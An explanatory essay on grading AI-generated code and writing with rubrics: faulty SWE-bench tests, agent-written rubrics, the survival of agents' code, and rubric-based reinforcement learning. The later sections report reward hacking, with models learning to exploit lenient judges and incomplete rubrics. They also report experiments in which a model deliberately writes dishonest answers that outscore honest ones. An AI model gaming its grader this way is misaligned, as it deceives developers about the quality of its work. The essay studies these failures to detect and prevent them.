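The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that seemed hard, and a faulty test often makes a problem seem hard. But even if the other 362 problems have no faults, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave a lower estimate of 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one problem, so most of the failures in this small sample were real.

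The auditors distinguished narrow tests from wide ones. A narrow test requires a detail that the programmer should be free to choose. One problem required labels in diagrams, but its tests needed a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. A wide test checks for work that nobody requested. In another problem, the description covered one missing solution in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

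Gerek and colleagues describe a case from Django, a framework for building websites, which crashed when it received a year outside the allowed range. Thirteen of the 15 AI systems they studied extended Django's existing error handling to cover the new case. The human solution returned the text "0-0-0" instead. The test accepts only that exact text, which the description doesn't mention, and all 15 systems failed it.

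OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains why this happens. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that one change works, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. Before a rubric author decides to disqualify code for failing the tests, she should ask someone to solve the problem in a different way and check whether that solution passes.

### Writing criteria from the repository

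A written rubric could cover some of what tests miss and accept solutions that they wrongly reject. But a rubric based only on the description of a problem will be vague, because its author doesn't know how the project does things. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent find this out first. Their method, developed at Scale AI, has four steps:

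1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the problem description and the repository, meaning all the project's files, as they stood before the fix. It searches for the relevant code and reads it.
2. The agent writes yes-or-no criteria under four headings. "File change" covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, and "spec alignment" whether they do what the description asks. "Integrity" covers shortcuts and collateral damage, such as weakening a test or renaming things unnecessarily, and "runtime" covers whether the code is likely to run properly. Each criterion gets a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
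3. A judge, GPT-5, reads the description, the criteria and a patch, and marks each criterion as met or not met. It doesn't run the code.
4. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

One problem concerned how a documentation tool displays keyboard keys. Without access to the repository, the model wrote that a patch should modify the file "that contains HTML generation logic". After searching the repository, it named the class to change and its file. A judge that sees only the patch can check the second version much more easily.

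The researchers tested the method by having two fairly small models write 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified and submitting the patch with the highest score. The table shows how many problems each way of choosing solved, according to the benchmark's own tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 49.0% | 33.6% |
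| By a judge without a rubric | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| By the agent's rubric | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| By the benchmark's own tests | 65.6% | 51.4% |

The last row is the best possible result, so the rubric achieved a little over half of the available improvement over random choice. Writing each rubric cost about 25 cents, and grading each patch cost less than a cent.

When the agent wrote its criteria without access to the repository, the success rate fell by 1.4 points for the first model and 4.0 for the second. For the second model, the rate was then slightly lower than with a judge that had no rubric. Access to the repository therefore seems to matter, though how much depends on which model wrote the patches.

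### What agreement with tests can prove

Raghavendra and colleagues also checked how well rubric scores separated patches that pass the tests from patches that fail. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The scores reached 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's patches.

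This is good evidence that the rubrics detect whether code works, but not that they detect what tests miss. A rubric that matched maintainers perfectly would give low scores to roughly half of the passing patches in METR's study, so it would agree with the tests less than a rubric that ignored readability and scope. An author who keeps revising a rubric to raise its agreement with tests may therefore remove the criteria she most needs, which are the ones that cover what tests miss.

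The researchers separately examined the criteria failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They classified 54% of these criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misguided. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the work, takes this to mean that rubrics are often right when they disagree with tests.

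But the classifier was GPT-5, which had also been the judge that failed the patches. This time it had the human solution and the tests, but it may still have been biased towards its own verdicts. No maintainer reviewed the disagreements. Even if the 54% is accurate, nearly half of the rubric's extra objections would waste a reviewer's time.

Gerek and colleagues, who work at Faros AI, reuse the method for a different purpose. They want the score to measure how much of a task a patch completes, so that a company can compare coding agents on its own projects without setting up tests. They tell the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet, and to give tests and release notes the lowest weight. The agent aims for about N criteria, where

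N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

and L is the number of lines that the human solution changed. A 60-line change would get about 13 criteria.

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches from 15 AI systems and calculated the AUC separately for each of the 400 problems that had both passing and failing patches. It averaged 0.826. The rubrics ranked the patches perfectly on 27% of these problems and did no better than chance on 9%. The average isn't comparable with the 0.886 reported by Raghavendra and colleagues, who pooled patches from different problems. Pooling may have raised their figure somewhat, because on easy problems most patches both pass and score well.

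Such a check reveals little about some criteria, as the results for the separate headings show. The file-change criteria gave an AUC of 0.773, but the integrity criteria gave only 0.583. A patch can leave every test and unrelated file untouched and still not fix the fault, so integrity predicts passing poorly. Maintainers still have good reason to care about integrity, but a rubric author who chose weights to predict test results would give it almost no weight.

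The scores also separated passing patches from failing ones less well when a stronger system wrote them. The weakest system's passing patches averaged 0.48 points more than its failing ones, but for the strongest system the difference was only 0.06. Some of the strongest system's failures may be near misses or correct solutions that a narrow test rejected, but the judge may also be giving credit for code that merely looks competent. Even among patches that passed none of the tests they were supposed to fix, better systems got higher scores. The test results can't show whether those higher scores were justified, so maintainers would have to rank the patches to find out.

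### Errors that the score conceals

Individual cases from Gerek and colleagues show rubrics doing both better and worse than tests. One Django patch was supposed to stop a default sorting rule from affecting how results were grouped. It also stopped explicitly requested sorting from affecting the grouping, an effect it should have preserved, and the tests didn't detect this mistake. The rubric had a criterion for it, and the patch scored 0.083, while the human solution scored 0.958. However, much of that difference came from other criteria, some of which required the human programmer's approach or were wrongly marked as failed.

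Another patch scored 0.943 even though a badly formed line stopped the program from loading. Any syntax checker would have found the fault in a second. In a third case, four patches made the same one-line change to a default setting, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

Repeated grading would not have exposed most such errors. When the judge graded the same patches five times with the same rubric, its verdicts on individual criteria differed in only 4.8% of cases, but when the agent wrote a new rubric for the same problem, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Scores therefore varied much more because of the choice of criteria than because of the judge's inconsistency, so anyone comparing two patches should grade them with the same rubric.

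Accepted human solutions also lost marks under the agent's rubrics. They averaged 0.814, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. They lost the most marks on the file change criteria, which Raghavendra and colleagues also found could be too prescriptive about where to edit. The instruction to accept any correct solution evidently didn't always work. Gerek and colleagues say it is "not established" that the score measures how fully a patch meets requirements, beyond the score's agreement with tests.

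### Why complexity counts and linters are weak substitutes

A program can measure some features of code that seem related to maintainability. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For simple code, this is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with three "if" statements has a complexity of 4. A linter flags suspicious or non-standard code, such as an unused variable. Both checks are quick and consistent, and a linter saves reviewers from commenting on spacing.

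But maintainability depends on what people will later want to change, and neither program has that information. Suppose a programmer splits a function with a complexity of 11 into ten functions, each with one decision. Each now has a complexity of 2, but the reader may have to open all ten to follow one calculation. The split helps if each function does a separate job that somebody may want to change, but the measured complexity falls by the same amount either way. Similarly, a linter will accept a function called `save_order` that also sends an email.

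*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 works on measuring research software. It concludes that many quality measures are easy to automate but vary in how well they predict later maintenance, and transfer poorly between programming languages and fields. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which code's change history predicted defects better than measurements of the code itself.

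Some direct evidence also comes from projects that use coding agents. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) used SonarQube, a popular program, to measure technical debt, the future work that shortcuts in code will cause. Projects with more debt at the start tended to change agents' code sooner relative to human code, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Xia and Miller also mention a study of 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, in which complexity and automated warnings rose and stayed high, and development eventually slowed.

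Such measures may therefore help show that a whole project is deteriorating, but they are less useful for deciding whether to merge one small change. They are also easy to satisfy without improving the code, so a rubric should give little or no credit for meeting them. The complexity count could instead prompt a reviewer to look at a function that has suddenly become much more complicated.

### What happens to code after it is merged

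A software project's history eventually shows which merged lines somebody had to correct. This provides an independent outcome to check grades against, which Sadler said grading lacks. Xia and Miller used such histories to compare agents' code with people's in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They followed each added line until a later edit changed or deleted it, and classified the purpose of that edit.

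Overall, agents' lines of code didn't last significantly longer or shorter than people's. The estimated rate of change was 11% higher for agents' lines, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher. The rate of corrections, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review also tended to change agents' code sooner, relative to human code. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with a relative rate of change about 6% higher. This fits the idea that reviewers catch faults that tests miss, but it is a correlation, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

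Rahman and colleagues list conflicting findings from other researchers about how long agents' code lasts, and argue that measurement choices may explain much of the disagreement. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying, for example, how to follow a line when it moves and whether to count each line or each pull request once.

One of these choices is whether to count files that a project copies from elsewhere or generates automatically. Replacing such a file modifies all its lines at once. In the researchers' data, these files held 34% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. Somebody later modified 30% of the human lines when these files were excluded. Including them raised that share to 50%, which made human code look much less durable.

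The choices mattered most for Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only three did. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mainly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choices changed the size of this difference but hardly ever its direction.

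Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They found no significant overall difference either, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they identified corrections. Keyword rules agreed only modestly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed much more closely (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller had combined rules with a language model, and their classifier agreed closely with one researcher's labels on 100 edits (0.94). Xia and Miller's 49% may well be right, but it needs confirming with other classifiers and projects.

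Anyone who wants to check a rubric against later events can learn from this dispute. They could score a few hundred pull requests when projects merge them, wait six months and see whether those with low scores needed more bug fixes. They should compare pull requests only within the same project, count each one once, leave out copied and generated files, and have people label a sample of the fixes. They should also settle these choices before looking at the results.

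Even then, a line that nobody changes isn't necessarily good. It may be in a feature nobody uses, or be so confusing that programmers avoid it. The history also contains only merged code, so it can't show whether the rubric was right about the patches maintainers rejected.

### A rubric for one small pull request

Suppose a programmer or an agent submits a pull request of about 30 lines to stop the online shop from charging customers twice when they click "pay" twice. The rubric below assigns each criterion to the cheapest judge that can assess it properly. The weights are illustrative.

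| Criterion | Who judges | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All existing tests pass | Tool | Required |
| A new test clicks "pay" twice and finds one charge, and the same test fails on the old code | Tool | Required |
| The linter and syntax checker give no new warnings | Tool | Required |
| The customer also pays once if the browser resends the payment after a lost connection | Model | Weight 3 |
| A customer whose first payment fails can try again | Model | Weight 3 |
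| Every edit serves the fix | Model | Weight 2 |
| The code reuses the shop's existing way of looking up payments, or explains why it can't | Model | Weight 2 |
| The description explains what caused the double charge | Model | Weight 1 |
| The new code is where a maintainer would expect to find it | Maintainer | Decides the merge |
| The change will be easy to adapt when the shop adds a second payment company | Maintainer | Decides the merge |

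The tools run first, so nobody spends time reviewing code that doesn't load. The model needs repository access to grade the criterion about looking up payments, and it should quote the lines that support each verdict so the maintainer can check them. It should also come from a different company than any model that wrote the patch, since model judges can favour code from their own model family.

The maintainer's two criteria depend on knowledge that may not be in the repository. An agent can read every file and not know that the shop is negotiating with a second payment company. The maintainer should form her own view of the patch before she sees the model's verdicts, and write down her reason if she rejects it. If she often gives the same reason, she can try it as a new criterion for the model.

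Before using the rubric, its author should try it on a patch that looks good but doesn't fix the bug. For example, a patch might disable the "pay" button after the first click and enable it again if the payment fails. This patch is short, tidy and easy to describe, and it passes the new test, but the customer will still pay twice if the browser resends the payment. It fails only the first of the model's criteria, so it gets 8 of 11 points, or 0.73.

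That score is too high for a patch that leaves part of the fault in place. The author could make the criterion about lost connections required, but then the model would reject a good patch if it misjudged that one criterion. A better option is to write a test that sends the same payment request to the server twice, and to move the criterion to the tool's part of the table.

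## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric score

A rubric that matches experts' choices on existing work can still fail once a developer trains a model on its scores. Suppose 1 in 100 essays on closing a high street to cars backs its claims with true but irrelevant figures, and the rubric gives these essays full marks. Only about 2% of pairs of essays will include one, so the rubric can still agree with experts on the better essay in almost every pair. But a model in training writes many thousands of essays, and whenever one with irrelevant figures scores well, the next update makes similar essays more likely. Eventually most of the model's essays may have this flaw, which was rare in the essays used to test the rubric.

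The model doesn't need any intention to cheat, and it may find ways of passing that the rubric's author never imagined.

### One training step

In the simplest version, the reward is the standard weighted average, with each criterion scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Many developers use this reward, R, in a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, the judge grades each one, and the computer works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average:

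A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary, and researchers call A the advantage. Here is one step with four essays, using the essay rubric with weights of 3 for organisation, 3 for supporting detail, 2 for word choice and 2 for mechanics:

| Essay | Criteria passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisation, supporting detail, mechanics | 0.8 | +1.41 |
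| 2 | Organisation, mechanics | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Supporting detail, mechanics | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Mechanics | 0.2 | −1.41 |

The update makes the word choices in essay 1 slightly more likely and those in essay 4 slightly less likely. The developer then repeats the process with other prompts, often for hundreds of steps.

All four essays pass on mechanics, so that criterion doesn't separate their scores. Qualities that the rubric omits don't separate them either, but training can still change how often the model produces those qualities. If essay 4 is the only one with an original argument, the model becomes less likely to write original arguments. If essay 1 has seven headings, the model becomes more likely to use headings, although no criterion mentions them.

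### Gains from training on rubrics

Training on rubrics can work well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), as cited by Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *ImpossibleRubrics*, reports relative gains of up to 31% on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with training on a judge's direct rating of each response. A 31% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 39. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the gain was up to 7%. HealthBench itself grades responses against written criteria, so rubric training could be expected to do well on it.

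*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to handle writing requests ranging from finance to fiction. For each request, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposed 15 to 20 qualities that a good response should have and merged them into five to eight. It then described what a response at each level of each quality would look like. For an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the writer explains the connection. The small models received the rubric along with the request, both in training and in use.

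On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 requests, the smaller writer model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger one's from 0.713 to 0.871. Reinforcement learning contributed only 0.047 of the smaller model's 0.182 gain. The rest came from an earlier stage, in which the model imitated responses that had scored well, and from having a good rubric in the prompt. Scores also depended on how the rubrics were built. When Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in a single call, the same training produced a score of only 0.766.

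Language models produced these scores, but four experts also graded anonymous responses. Their average score for the smaller writer model rose from 0.546 to 0.708, which is good evidence that the improvement wasn't just an error by the automated judges. However, the experts used the same criteria, scale and combination rule as the judges. Their scores could show that a judge had misapplied a criterion, but they didn't measure any quality that the criteria left out.

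In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, scoring them with a rubric closer to an editor's concerns. The rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths, such as pacing, depth of character and a distinctive voice, and deducts up to 151 for ten kinds of fault, including generic language, predictability and over-explanation. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric doesn't list, so unlisted qualities have a small influence on the score.

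The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B using 1,388 stories from published anthologies. Each training group contained five stories by the model and one by a human author. The human story usually scored higher, which gave the model a better example to learn from. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge during training, and GPT-5.4 graded the final model. The model's rubric score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, while human stories scored 68.7. A model trained without the human stories in each group scored 49.7, so the rubric and judge account for most of the gain.

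Two people then rated 60 pieces of writing without knowing which model had written each one, and the researchers compared the models by overall rating. The trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, counting ties as half a win. It effectively tied with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, winning 51.2%. The raters used a different rubric from the one used in training, and their overall scores agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.36).

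Gemini 3 Flash favored the trained model more strongly than the two readers did. When it compared stories by the same two models on another set of prompts, it rated the trained model 134 Elo points higher, which would normally correspond to winning about 68% of the time. The prompts differed and there were only two readers, but Gemini's stronger preference is what one would expect if the model had partly adapted to what the judge used in its training scores highly.

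### A judge that gives credit too easily

It is hard to study how models exploit a judge when nobody knows exactly what the judge gets wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced a known error into the grading. One judge graded responses normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if a response had an irrelevant feature. The feature was a set of particular words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score but recorded the normal score separately, so they could see when the two diverged.

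They tried each feature on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the training score kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. In the other two runs the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because the feature appeared too rarely in its responses for training to reinforce it.

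The researchers also measured how often each feature accompanied good responses in the first 60 steps. On both sets of tasks, the more often it did, the sooner the hacking began. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it is worrying for anyone who grades prose, because clear headings and careful caveats often accompany good work. A judge's bias toward them may therefore be among the easiest for a model to find.

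The damage could be large. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after normal training, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, some of the hacked models' scores barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models' habits happened to suit that judge. A developer who checks a trained model only with a second language model could therefore miss the problem.

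Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied real judges without planting errors in them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score had to come from the judges.

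With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

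The same divergence appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of the criterion, such as including one of two necessary facts. In 35%, it credited a point that the response only implied or left out, and in 29%, it credited a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore reduces these errors but probably won't eliminate them.

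### A rubric that leaves something out

A perfect judge would still apply an incomplete rubric. To find out how much this mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and compared it with its untrained version. When the three panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

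| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics explain this reversal better than judge leniency, which can't account for it because the same judges gave both verdicts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required something to be present, and less than 9% was on criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

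Replacing the weak judge with the stronger one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Most of the loss with a weak judge therefore seems to come from the judge's errors, while much of the remaining loss with a good one comes from criteria missing from the rubric.

These results have weaknesses. No person compared the answers, and the researchers trained each model only once. The judges without a rubric also had to rate conciseness, which may have made them harsher on long answers. The evidence on presence criteria is a correlation, and testing the explanation properly would require changing the balance of criteria and training again.

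The missing criteria in this study weren't tacit, since anyone can say that a medical answer should be correct and to the point. But it was hard to list in advance every way an answer to a particular question might go wrong. A quality that nobody has put into words is at least as vulnerable in training, because losing it wouldn't lower the score on any criterion. The comparison without a rubric could still reveal the loss if the people making it can recognise the quality, because they only have to say which answer is better.

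Something like this happened when Rajendhran and colleagues trained story-writing models towards the rubric's six strengths. The models produced "systematically purple prose". The researchers hadn't thought to penalise it until they saw it, and then added overwrought language to the list of faults. The new criterion didn't fully solve the problem. The two human readers still found the final model's language too heavy and full of jargon, and one said that many of its puns seemed forced. The word "overwrought" conveys only part of what a good editor knows about how much flourish a story can take.

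### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A model that writes rubrics can also leave out the most important requirement of a task. Qin and colleagues tested this with 169 questions that demand a firm conclusion from evidence that doesn't support one. An honest answer has to explain that the evidence is insufficient. For each question, a model wrote a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 read it and wrote an answer to score as high as possible. A separate judge then graded that answer and an honest one. Finally, Opus 5 checked its answer against a certificate, a prepared list of what the evidence does and doesn't support.

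In one case, the task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Under the rubric, the lack of trials counted as a probability of zero, so an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 questions used to compare 11 rubric-writing models, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder questions, the lowest rate was 36%. But rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on those 45, so the questions could be graded fairly.

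No training took place in this study. The attacker could read the rubric and target its weaknesses, whereas a model in training often has to find them by trial and error. The researchers also chose the 45 questions because earlier rubrics had failed on them, which inflates the rates. The rates also depend heavily on the checker. For one model's rubrics on these questions, changing only the checker's configuration raised the exploitation rate from 33% to 76% or 67%, depending on the configuration. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a rubric will fail.

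The perfect record of the certificate-based rubrics shows how much it helps to know in advance which mistake a good answer must avoid. Someone can write down that mistake for a question about missing evidence, but nobody has a similar certificate for judging whether a story's ending feels earned.

### Asking several roles for criteria

One way to find missing criteria is to ask for them from several points of view. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write criteria in five roles: user, expert in the field, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A program combines the lists and removes criteria with identical wording.

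In the paper's example, someone asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from one viewpoint gives credit for listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy. The combined rubric gives credit for saying the request is impractical and proposing a narrower scope, and penalises unverifiable claims.

With GPT-OSS-120B writing and applying the criteria, the method's choice of the better response matched the human or benchmark label in 74.5% of pairs on RewardBench-2, compared with 64.4% for the best rival method. On PPE, another set of comparisons, the gain was smaller, from 54.4% to 57.8%. A small model trained on the combined rubrics also scored higher than one trained on the strongest single-viewpoint rubrics, by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and by 3.4 points on the harder part of HealthBench.

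This method can help when a criterion is missing only because nobody thought to mention it. Collins would say there is no deep reason that such a criterion is tacit, and prompting the model to think like a teacher may be enough to elicit it. But all five roles draw on the same model, so none of them can supply a criterion that the model can't express. The program also keeps criteria that repeat each other in different words, on the grounds that a point several roles make is probably important. Because the roles aren't independent, the repetition may only reflect the model's tendency to mention clarity.

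Human experts would bring knowledge that the model lacks, but they would still leave out anything none of them can put into words, and they might disagree about the rest.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric by trying to exploit it before a model is trained on it. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the response gets full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no change.

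The method resembles the one Roy and colleagues use to audit rubrics, but here the attacker exploits the whole rubric rather than one criterion, which makes the method better suited to finding missing criteria. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the other facts in the response.

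Across nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method, *Chasing the Tail*. The average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual response.

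The researchers then trained three small models on each method's rubrics, weighting all criteria equally. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares responses and can adjust for length, the smallest model's adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and to 22.8% with those from *Chasing the Tail*. Longer answers can't easily explain this advantage, since it remained after the adjustment, but a language model was again the judge.

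This approach works better for tacit criteria than asking for a list, because the quality judge only needs to recognise that something is wrong with a response. An editor could be the judge, and she might dislike a story that meets every criterion and only then find words for the reason. The system's own judge is a language model, however, and it will pass any defect it can't detect. If it scores purple prose highly, the repairs will never remove that defect.

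Repairing the rubric is harder because the system has to express the defect as a criterion that covers a single requirement and contains everything the grader needs to know. A fact such as France's location fits this form, but an ending that feels earned doesn't. The system would therefore either produce no criterion or write a simpler rule that happens to catch the bad story, such as requiring an early clue. A model could then learn to include the clue and still write an ending that feels unearned.

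### Hiding some criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses reward hacking by randomly hiding some of the criteria during training, so that no single criterion is always part of the model's reward.

Grading each response on a random subset of equally weighted criteria doesn't change which responses score best on average. Suppose a rubric has ten such criteria and the judge uses a random five for each response. A trick that satisfies one criterion now earns a reward only half the time, but it earns a fifth of the total instead of a tenth, so its average reward is unchanged. A response that passes all ten criteria also gets full marks whichever five the judge uses. Hiding criteria this way may still help, for example if the extra variation stops a model from settling early on a single trick.

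Grading on a random selection of rubric criteria can't help with a missing criterion, tacit or not, because the selection only includes criteria already in the rubric. An answer that is complete, long and partly false would score well on almost any five of the criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

A developer could instead keep some criteria out of training and use them as a test. If a model improves on the criteria it trained on but not on the others, it has probably learnt something narrow. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on one set of learned rubrics and its score on a second set fell. Like the training criteria, such a test covers only what somebody has written down.

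### Knowing when to stop

Developers can limit the damage by stopping training before the score and the quality diverge too far. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a way to decide when to stop that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write responses, and compare how likely the model is to write those responses with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the difference shrinks, because the model already writes as if it had been given the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising until about the end, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop.

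Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training records and looks for a change in style between early and late responses. Its best version estimated the step at which hacking began in each of six runs, and its estimates fell outside the correct ranges by a total of only 11 steps. Each run contained a single planted feature, though, and real judges have many weaknesses at once.

Neither signal is designed to detect a criterion missing from the rubric. The first compares the model's writing with what the model would write if it followed the rubric, so the result can look excellent while the model learns to follow an incomplete rubric. The agent might notice that stories are growing more ornate, but to recognize this as a problem, it would need some sense of how ornate a good story should be.

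A developer needs experts in the field to check whether the model's work is improving along with its rubric score. She can save a copy of the model every hundred steps or so and ask them to compare its work blind with that of an earlier copy. With 50 independent comparisons, they would have to prefer one copy at least 33 times for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If they prefer the earlier copy while the rubric score is still rising, she should stop training and ask them about the pairs where the later copy lost. If the experts can name the fault, as Rajendhran and colleagues did with purple prose, she can add a criterion and resume. Otherwise, she can still go back to the earlier copy.
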